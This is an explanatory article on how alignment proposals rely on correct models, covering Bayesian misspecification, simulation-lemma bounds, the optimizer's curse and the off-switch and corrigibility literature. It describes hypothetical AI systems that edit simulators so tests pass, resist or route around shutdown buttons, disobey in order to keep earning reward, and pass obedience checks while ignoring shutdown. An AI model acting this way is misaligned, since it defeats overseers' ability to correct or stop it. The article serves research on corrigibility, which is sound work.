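# When alignment proposals assume a correct model of the world or of human preferences

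## What it means for a model to be wrong, and how a safety argument can depend on it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to keep them open to correction when they do not. An alignment proposal normally comes with an argument for why it would work. Most of these arguments, whether theorems or informal, rely at some point on a model, which is a simplified description that stands in for the real thing. For example, a robot's planner uses a description of how the room changes when the robot's arm moves, and training a chatbot on human ratings depends on someone's description of how the ratings relate to what the raters want.

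As the statistician George Box wrote in 1976, "all models are wrong," and a good deal of statistical work since then has examined which conclusions hold anyway. A proof that a system is safe if its model is correct doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong. In those cases, the system might be almost as safe as it would be with a correct model, or not safe at all.

### Three kinds of model and three holders

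A *world model* describes how the environment works and what actions lead to. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it, even though nothing is wrong with the robot's goal.

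A *model of preferences* describes what people want. In technical work it is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent understands the grid very well but has the wrong idea of what the operator wants.

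A *human model* describes how people's choices or judgements depend on what they want, including whether they know the relevant facts, how often they make mistakes, and how far ahead they plan. It is easy to overlook because a learner sees only behaviour, yet the learner needs it to infer preferences from that behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes people have full knowledge will conclude that this person wanted a walk. The machine is right about the café's opening hours and the route, but its one false assumption, about what the person knew, leads it to a wrong conclusion about what the person likes.

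That mistake can be very hard to see in the data. Steinhardt and Evans also consider someone who spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying dull tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A system that models the goal correctly can reach 100%, but it scores worse than the first if small errors elsewhere in its model make more than 1% of its predictions wrong.

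It also matters who holds the model. The *designer* fixes a system's models, objectives and safeguards before it runs. The *overseer* judges, corrects or stops the system during training or use. The machine has its own models, which it may revise as evidence comes in, but an assumption the designer wrote into the code does not change. One holder's error can also lead to another's. Suppose a manager, acting as overseer, approves a coding agent's work in the false belief that the agent ran its tests. The manager has a wrong world model. If the designer assumed that managers approve only sound work, the designer has a wrong human model. The agent, learning from the approvals, may then wrongly conclude that the manager wants confident reports, which gives it a wrong model of preferences.

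### How a learner grows certain of something false

Whether evidence can correct a wrong model depends on which hypotheses the learner can consider.

A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its adjustable parts (its parameters) matches the truth. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) formally defines a family of probability distributions p(·; θ) as correctly specified if some parameter value θ* generates the data, and misspecified if no value does. The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses is called *realizability*. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence (the prior) and updates it afterwards (the posterior). For such a learner, realizability means that the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain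 of truth".

Realizability makes strong guarantees possible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies a theorem of Doob's to a learner with a countable list of theories. If the true theory has nonzero prior probability, then with probability one its posterior probability tends to 1, and it eventually becomes and remains the most probable theory on the list.

A learner that has ruled out the truth from the start can still converge, but only to a false hypothesis. For example, a learner might assume that a fair coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.7. It starts with equal priors and sees 50 heads in 100 flips. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. Fifty such pairs give odds of (8/7)^50, or about 794 to 1, which means the learner assigns 99.9%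 probability to a false hypothesis. After 1,000 flips, half of them heads, the odds are about 10^29 to 1.

The posterior favours 0.4 because it is closer to the truth than 0.7 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount per observation by which a hypothesis falls short of the truth in log-probability. For the fair coin, the divergence is about 0.020 for 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7. Multiplying the difference of 0.067 by 100 flips gives the logarithm of 794. Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966: under mild conditions, the posterior settles on whichever available hypotheses are closest to the truth in this sense. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to models with infinitely many adjustable parts. The effect of a bad prior usually fades as data accumulate, but Jewson writes that more data generally cannot relieve the problem of a misspecified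 model.

A learner can become confident in one wrong hypothesis even when another is no worse. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the hypotheses that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. If the coin is fair, these are equally wrong, but the learner will often be strongly convinced of one of them. With 55 heads in 100 flips, the odds for 0.8 are 4^10, about a million to one, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven in more than a third of runs. Further flips can reverse the odds to favor 0.2.

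Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the learner's list, so the posterior doesn't show whether all of them are poor. A separate check of fit can reveal this, given enough data. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads gives 50 or more heads in 100 flips about 3% of the time, which is unusual but not alarming, while 500 or more in 1,000 would be practically impossible. However, someone has to run this check and decide beforehand what happens if it fails. This matters for any safeguard that relies on the machine's own uncertainty, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not the truth was on the list.

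*Embedded Agency* notes that even without realizability, a Bayesian learner's predictions, scored by log-probability, never score worse than those of any hypothesis on its list by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior. For the two-hypothesis coin, that amount is log 2 in total, no matter how many flips there are. But the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables may be bad. A person's preferences are a hidden variable, so a machine can predict people about as well as its best hypothesis allows and still be badly wrong about what they want, as in the example of the 99 dull days. *Embedded Agency* also gives a reason to expect that realizability will normally fail. A machine that is part of its environment cannot hold an exact model of that environment, because the model would have to contain the machine.

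### Graceful degradation and collapse

If some error is unavoidable, safety depends on how the loss varies with the size of the error. Protection *degrades gracefully* if the loss has a bound that shrinks to zero as the model's error does, and *collapses* if an arbitrarily small error can remove the protection or cause a large loss.

The standard example of graceful degradation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act by collecting reward. Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ of 0.99 makes a reward one step later worth 99% as much. The most that any policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) can earn is then 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Now let the machine's model give slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. In each state, add up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and let ε be the largest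 such total. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the gap between what a policy earns in the model and what it earns in reality. If the model has the rewards right, the gap is at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5. The bound goes to zero with the error, so the degradation is graceful by definition. But an error of 0.01 means that the model misplaces only half a percent of the probability at each step, since misplaced probability is counted both where it is missing and where it is added. Even then, the lemma allows the model to be wrong by about half of the total available reward.

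Part of this comes from slack in the proof. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) observe that the usual derivation adds more misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted futures, and get a bound of 33.1 for the same numbers. This bound cannot be improved, because they also construct a case that reaches it. In that case, a state gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1-in-200 chance per step of dropping into a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. A model that leaves out this transition, so that the reward continues forever, is off by half a percent per step. It predicts a value of 100 when the true value is about 67, which makes its prediction about 50% too high.

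A machine that picks its policy by planning in the wrong model can do even worse. The model may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the one the machine picks, so the loss can reach twice the bound.

| One-step error ε | Classic bound | Exact bound | Limit on the loss if the machine plans in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.1 | 495 (no information) | 83.2 | 100 (everything) |

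The figures are out of a possible 100. They also get worse as the machine takes more distant rewards into account. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the classic bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If the discount factor γ rises to 0.999 and the error stays at 0.01, the exact bound is about 833 out of a possible 1,000.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent statement of collapse, in this case for models of preferences. It assumes that training can guarantee that a machine's values agree with human values on all but a fraction β of the possible states of the world, and that the machine then optimises the world without limit. If humans regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic set of machine values satisfies this guarantee unless β is less than one divided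 by the number of states, which would require the machine's values to be exactly right. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches. Humans score the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The machine agrees about the first three but gives the crash 1.0. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and agreement on all but one of them would still permit the crash. A second theorem covers a continuous world and also allows small disagreements everywhere. Catastrophic values can still satisfy the guarantee, however strict it is, which the proof shows by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its worst point.

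These theorems prove that such values exist but do not show how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and concede that their spiked function is not natural. They expect most natural candidates to be fine under a strict test.

The two results also show how much depends on what counts as a "small" error. The simulation lemma assumes that the error is small in every state, while Cross and colleagues assume that it occurs in few states but can be any size there. If the machine's values were within δ of human values everywhere, choosing by the machine's values could cause a loss of at most 2δ, and the collapse would not occur. Tests on samples mostly provide assurance only that errors are rare.

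### Why search finds the errors

A model's rare errors matter more when a machine optimises than when it acts at random. Suppose a model misjudges 1% of the available options, rating them far above their real worth. A random choice lands on a misjudged option 1% of the time. An optimiser that takes the top-rated of 300 independent options avoids a misjudged one only if the model judges all 300 correctly, which happens with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. So it picks a misjudged option about 95% of the time. With ten options the figure is about 10%, and with a thousand it is nearly 100%.

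The result of that sum depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the 300 options are minor variations on one plan, the model will probably get them all right or all wrong, and the figure falls back towards 1%. Underrated options do no comparable damage, because the optimiser passes them over. The sum applies best to a machine that searches widely through plans unlike those used to test the model.

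*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, because an overestimate helped put it on top. This happens even if every estimate is right on average and no option is badly misjudged. If the options are equally good, the chosen one is overestimated on average by about 1.5 times the typical error when there are ten, and 3.2 times when there are a thousand. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) shows the converse, that an accurate estimate is rarely the highest, with an auction in which ten bidders value the same item. A bidder who knows its exact worth wins only when all nine others guess low, which happens about one time in five hundred.

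The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that score well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through the case of a change that makes the system worse, scored by an unbiased test whose noise is as large as the harm. The system accepts the change when it scores above zero, and in those cases the test overestimates it by an average of 1.53 times the harm. The accepted change therefore looks, on average, like an improvement about half as large as the harm it does.

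Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's average accuracy and average calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right) do not guarantee reliable predictions about the plans a planner selects. The planner tends to select plans with the most attractive predictions, and those predictions are disproportionately likely to be mistaken.

Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a flawed reward function, and compare it with an agent that acts at random. The random agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over, because doing serious damage takes skill. Under their conditions, the skilled agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One severe condition is that the agent can infer nothing about how good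 one outcome is from how good another is. They relax this only by sorting outcomes into groups, so that the agent generalises perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. They also prove that if the agent optimises only to a limited degree, even a little information about preferences can make it better than the random agent.

### When several safeguards fail together

The usual response to unreliable safeguards is to use several, which engineers call defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions, in which case nine of them add no protection.

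Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first released as a preprint in 2025, ask which of these pictures fits alignment research. They took seven techniques:

- training on human ratings;
- training on ratings from another AI;
- debate between AIs before a human judge;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty;
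- Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the combined result.

They set these against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. Capabilities may reach extreme levels or jump suddenly. A system may learn early to feign good behaviour, or AI systems may collude. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in general. Judging work may be hardly easier than doing it. Behaviour that is good in training may generalise dangerously to new situations.

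Of the 49 pairings of a technique with a possible weakness, Dung and Mai mark 27 as vulnerable, 19 as not vulnerable and three as unclear. Three cheap techniques, training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five weaknesses, and Dung and Mai mark the last two identically throughout. Six of the seven techniques are exposed to dangerous generalisation. The exception is Scientist AI, which developers may find too costly to adopt. The most promising pair is debate and representation engineering, which share only one clear weakness, dangerous generalisation.

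All of this is the authors' judgement from reading the literature. They ran no experiments and call the work exploratory. The table and the text do not always match. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Two techniques with the same weakness also may not fail at the same time, so the counts do not directly measure how correlated their failures are. The analysis is still useful for deciding where to look for common causes of failure.

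A wrong model is not among the seven conditions, though the difficulty of judging work is close to it. It could cause many safeguards to fail together. Suppose ten safeguards are otherwise independent but all rely on one world model, and there is a one in a hundred chance that this model is wrong in a way that defeats them all. The chance of total failure is then also about one in a hundred, however unlikely they are to fail for other reasons. Shared biases limit the benefit of adding judges in the same way. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random disagreements average out, so the panel becomes more confident while remaining nearly as biased as a single member.

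The off-switch game, reward inference, reward modelling, debate, shielding and guaranteed safe AI all depend on a model, as do the methods designed for a model that may be wrong. The same questions apply to each. Is the model the designer's, the overseer's or the machine's? Does it describe the environment, what people want, or how their behaviour shows what they want? As the error grows from zero, does the loss grow gradually or jump? Would anyone notice the failure in time, given that a learner can be 99.9% confident and still wrong? If someone does notice, what does the system fall back on, and does the fallback use the same model?

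## The off-switch game: a machine that defers because it is unsure what people want

The simplest fallback for a misbehaving machine is to switch it off. This only works if the machine lets people do it, and a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can rarely achieve the goal once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem in the form that later work has used. The paper calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite this incentive. At a minimum, a corrigible system tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its operators. It also repairs its safety measures, or at least reports when they break, and ensures that any new systems it builds can be corrected too.

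As a test case, Soares and colleagues imagined a machine with a shutdown button and listed five requirements. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button. It should neither prevent nor cause a press. It should build other machines only if they also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. They found no design that met all five requirements.

The obvious design gives the machine a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the off button. If the reward is too low, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the machine gains by getting people to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

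### Making the machine indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the machine value the two outcomes exactly equally. In his example, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it has no reason to seize the detonator. The designer can arrange this without understanding the AI's goals, but must be able to add a correction to its utility function (its numerical score for outcomes).

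In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine receives its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a utility for shutting down, U_S, plus a correction:

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

Here E means expected value. The correction replaces the machine's expected value from shutting down with the expected value it would have had from carrying on. The two outcomes are then worth the same to the machine, so it will not give up any value to change the chance that the switch is pressed.

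But the machine also has no incentive to keep the shutdown working. Suppose it writes the software that controls heavy machinery on a building site. If leaving out the code that halts the machinery on command saves it even slight effort, it will leave the code out, because the correction compensates it for whatever happens after someone presses the off switch.

The machine also has a reason to press its own button when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If the machine builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The average utility without a press then rises to 10, and the compensation for a press rises to match. The machine expects 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so it builds the arm.

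### Why an uncertain machine waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a machine that has a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their game has a human and a robot, and the robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility. The human knows how much a proposed action is worth, an amount U that may be negative. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three options:

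- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is not negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human's answer, the robot must make one choice for all cases, and the best expected value it can get is max(E[U], 0). The expected value of waiting is never lower than this, and it is strictly higher if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is the paper's main theorem, and it is closely related to the decision-theory rule that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

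For example, suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6 because the human blocks the action when U = −10.

The robot waits only because it treats the human's choice as evidence about U. If it thought the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would act. The argument therefore requires the robot to have a model of how the human chooses as well as a model of what the human prefers. It also assumes that the human knows what the action would do, so it runs into difficulty when the robot has information that the human lacks.

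### When the human makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs about U and any rate of human error. With only two choices available, every kind of irrationality comes down to some probability of picking the worse one. If the human in the example errs with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

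Deferring is worth more than acting, which has a value of 2, as long as e is below 40%. When the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot leans towards acting, it defers if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a confident robot defers only to a human it expects to make very few errors.

| What the robot believes about the action | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
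|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −100 | 8.9 | 9.9 | about 9% |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row matches a second result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that for a robot certain of U, waiting is no worse than its other options only if the human is perfectly rational. The third row shows that a larger possible loss makes the robot more willing to wait, as long as it assigns that loss some probability.

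The human can err by approving bad actions or by blocking good ones, but only the second mistake leaves the robot worse off than if it had acted alone. An overseer who stops anything doubtful therefore gives a confident robot more reason to bypass the switch than one who approves everything, which is awkward because most people would want an overseer to be cautious.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

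Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′ is how sharply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. A correction is any case where the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. The robot waits when the first term is larger. "The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot should not always wait, and gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

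A designer might try to keep the robot from disabling its off switch by making it extremely unsure of what the customer wants. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", this makes the robot less useful because it ignores things it could have learned about the customer, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The paper concludes that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

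### A sign error that no human can correct

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when they are not. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework now often called *assistance games*, in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. The off-switch game is a small example.

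In Carey's first game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ, and the human recommends an action. The machine infers what it can about θ from the recommendation before it chooses. If the code is right, the machine takes the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when θ is 1, for an average of about 1.5.

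Carey then supposes a 10% chance that the programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. The best possible average is about −1.05, so the human would do better never to turn the machine on.

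An off button does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. Carey adds such a button partway along the risky path. The faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it continues. The order to stop does not make it reconsider, because stopping is wrong for every value of θ under its formula. It can only conclude that the human made a mistake.

Next, Carey hard-codes the response to the button, so that the machine stops when told to, whatever it has calculated. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. A sound machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a second path to the same reward that avoids the button, the faulty machine takes it, because humans sometimes order a shutdown. This brings back the loss of 50 and makes the average negative again.

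Carey also tried adjusting the machine's rewards to stop it from avoiding the button. A large reward for shutting down makes both sound and faulty machines shut down, so the human gets no use from either. A simple form of utility indifference rewards the machine for shutting down with as much as it expected to earn when it reached the button. This works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it would slightly increase the reward, for instance because the button's parts are useful for something else. Making the machine exactly indifferent at every moment leaves its choice undefined, and if it breaks ties by asking the human, it asks about everything.

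The average harm from the sign error is proportional to its probability, q. The best average in the first game is 1.5 − 25.5q, which reaches zero when q is about 6%. But a machine that has the bug ignores the human completely.

The same split appears with a much milder error in the original off-switch game. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%, and the human errs 0.5% of the time. A robot with accurate beliefs waits and earns 9.85 on average. A robot that wrongly assigns the bad case zero probability acts at once and earns 9.8. The average loss is tiny and would shrink to zero along with the error, so by that measure the degradation is graceful. But the second robot never gives the human a chance to stop it, and if the bad case were worth −1,000,000, the same one-percentage-point error would lower the average payoff by about 10,000.

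### Testing for a wrong model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied which errors matter most when a human gives a robot a long series of orders. The robot estimates the human's preferences from the orders and does what it thinks the human would like best, even if that means disobeying. If its models are right, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that simply obeys, and it does better if the human makes mistakes. If its models are wrong, it may do worse than the obedient robot.

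A wrong assumption about how erratic the human is does no harm to a maximum-likelihood learner, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. If it assumes the human is twice as erratic as they really are, it infers preferences that are twice as strong but rank the actions the same way. A Bayesian learner, which would be the best choice with a correct model, weighs the orders against its prior. The assumed error rate sets that weight, so a wrong rate can change what the learner does.

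This protection covers only the amount of noise in the human's choices. It assumes that larger mistakes are rarer in the way the model describes, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not behave like this. Systematic mistakes are a harder problem for any method that infers rewards from behaviour.

Errors about what people care about are more serious. Suppose a delivery robot describes its three possible routes only by speed. Its model implies that the best route is the fastest if its owner likes speed and the slowest if its owner dislikes it, but never the middle one. If the owner orders the middle route because it avoids a school, the robot can't represent any preference that would explain the order, so it disobeys.

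In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than those with the correct model, and eventually did just as well. Milli and colleagues therefore advise giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

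They also propose a way for the robot to test whether its model is missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features nearly always agrees with the first order it receives, because almost any sensible order is the best choice under some set of preferences. So the robot obeys during an initial *burn-in* period and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If it disagrees too often, it concludes that its model is missing something and obeys from then on. With a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

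Carey replies with an example of a machine that passes the test despite having a broken model. The human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the machine's code treats the two as the same action, so its predictions are correct every time. After the burn-in the machine takes over, and because of how it carries out that action, it does the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown orders forever while recording perfect agreement with the human. Plain obedience is a good fallback because it does not depend on the model of preferences, but the trigger for it is weak because it relies on the machine's own list of actions.

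### Repeated play and costly answers

The off-switch game also assumes that there is only one round and that the machine loses nothing by asking the human. Relaxing either assumption can make the machine stop deferring, even if its beliefs are accurate.

Suppose a robot has 30 rounds and two possible tasks. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down, so it learns that the first task is harmful. It still thinks the second has an even chance of being worth +2 or −2 per round. If it stays on, does nothing and then proposes the second task, its expected reward over the remaining rounds is about 28. Its reward for shutting down is zero, so it disobeys.

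This disobedience is fairly mild, because the robot idles instead of carrying out the task the human rejected. Giving the human more possible answers can also remove the robot's incentive to disobey. If the human can reply "not that one" as well as "shut down", an order to shut down implies that none of the tasks is worth doing, so the robot gains nothing by staying on. But the robot has to believe that the human uses the two answers this way.

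Long plans are also harder to judge. A person who has a 2% chance of misjudging each step will misjudge at least one step of a 50-step plan about 64% of the time. Not every mistake leads to the wrong verdict, but the robot has more reason to discount the verdict. Asking about one step at a time makes each question easier but requires many more questions. In the earlier example, where the robot was 60% sure, asking raised the expected value from 2 to 6, so it was worth doing if the burden of asking was less than 4. When the robot is 99% sure, asking adds only 0.1. A household robot that asked before touching each plate would be safe but nearly useless, while one that weighs the burden of asking will sometimes act without permission.

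### A machine that has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, has a more general objection, which he calls *fully updated deference*. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to reduce its uncertainty, and once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is supposed to learn what people want, but whose only hypotheses are that they want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off.

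The machine now knows that blue paperclips were wrong. If it guesses between the two remaining options, it has a 50% chance of being right. Letting people switch it off looks better if they would then achieve more than half of what it thinks they want. If people would achieve 60%, the machine can still do better by refusing to be switched off, finding out which option is correct, and then making that. If finding out uses up 5% of the value, the machine achieves 95%. It can foresee this at the start, so it has a reason to resist even before it learns more. It never has to become certain, because it stops asking once more evidence would add less value than collecting it would use up.

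Soares and colleagues made a similar point before the off-switch game existed. They describe a machine whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The machine would learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about which drug to use, but the mistake is in the rule that determines what it learns.

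Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. They note that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

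Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell argued that a machine could be certain of something as bad as the paperclip goal only if its designers had given every other possibility zero probability, which they should never do. With a broad prior, the machine would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It would also have reason to ask whether to stay on, because even observing could do harm, for example by blocking a railway line. If the prior excluded people's true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, Russell argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

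Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that did what people want, but that machine still would not let them switch it off or edit the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's argument holds if the machine can end up with a wrong model that evidence cannot correct, and Russell's holds if it cannot.

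Russell's 0.1% is a limit on how much value people lose. If the learned utility function is instead badly wrong about one outcome in a thousand, Cross and colleagues showed that this kind of error can permit a catastrophe. Broad priors make such an error less likely, but no theorem in the off-switch literature rules it out, and more observation may not correct it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could build such a machine with current methods, because deep learning offers no obvious place to write in uncertainty about what people want. There has since been some progress. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Assistance Zero as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games. The system gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, where a player could have any of more than 10^400 goals.

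### Whether calibrated uncertainty is enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never argued that a machine with a wrong prior would defer, though some critics respond as if they had. "The Off-Switch Game" lists the effects of a misspecified model as future work and advises designers to represent uncertainty accurately. Defenders can also argue that strict obedience is a poor standard. If a calibrated machine is 99% sure what the human wants and the human is wrong more than 1% of the time, overruling the human is on average what the human would want.

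The arithmetic supports this, but it also shows how accurate the calibration has to be. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that an action is good, the stakes are equal on both sides, and the human gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If the human says stop, the chance that the action is really bad is

(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02),

or about 33%. A calibrated machine is right to carry on. Now suppose the machine is still 99% sure but is actually wrong 5% of the time. The chance that the action is bad after the human says stop is then about 72%, so the machine should stop. It does the same calculation as before and carries on. An overconfidence of four percentage points is enough to make it wrong in most of the cases where someone objects.

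Anyone who compared the machine's confidence with its results over a few hundred supervised decisions would probably notice the difference between 1% and 5%. This check is much harder for rare, high-stakes decisions because there are few results to count. The machine cannot do the check by introspection either, since its confidence may be as misplaced as that of the learner with the fair coin.

Calibration may well be enough for an assistant that makes many similar decisions and gets quick feedback on them. But it is a weak basis for an emergency stop, which is meant to work when something else has gone wrong, possibly the machine's estimate of its own reliability.

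### A shutdown that relies on less of the machine

Carey proposes making the shutdown depend on as little of the machine as possible. Some part of any system has to work for its off button to work, but that part need not include the whole prior, the reward function and the list of actions. He suggests a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, with code short enough for people to verify rigorously. The rest of the machine must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it, even if the machine's reward function and prior are wrong. Carey thought such systems were feasible but did not build one. His own games show that it is difficult to stop a machine from bypassing a safeguard, since the hard-coded response worked perfectly until the machine found a way around it.

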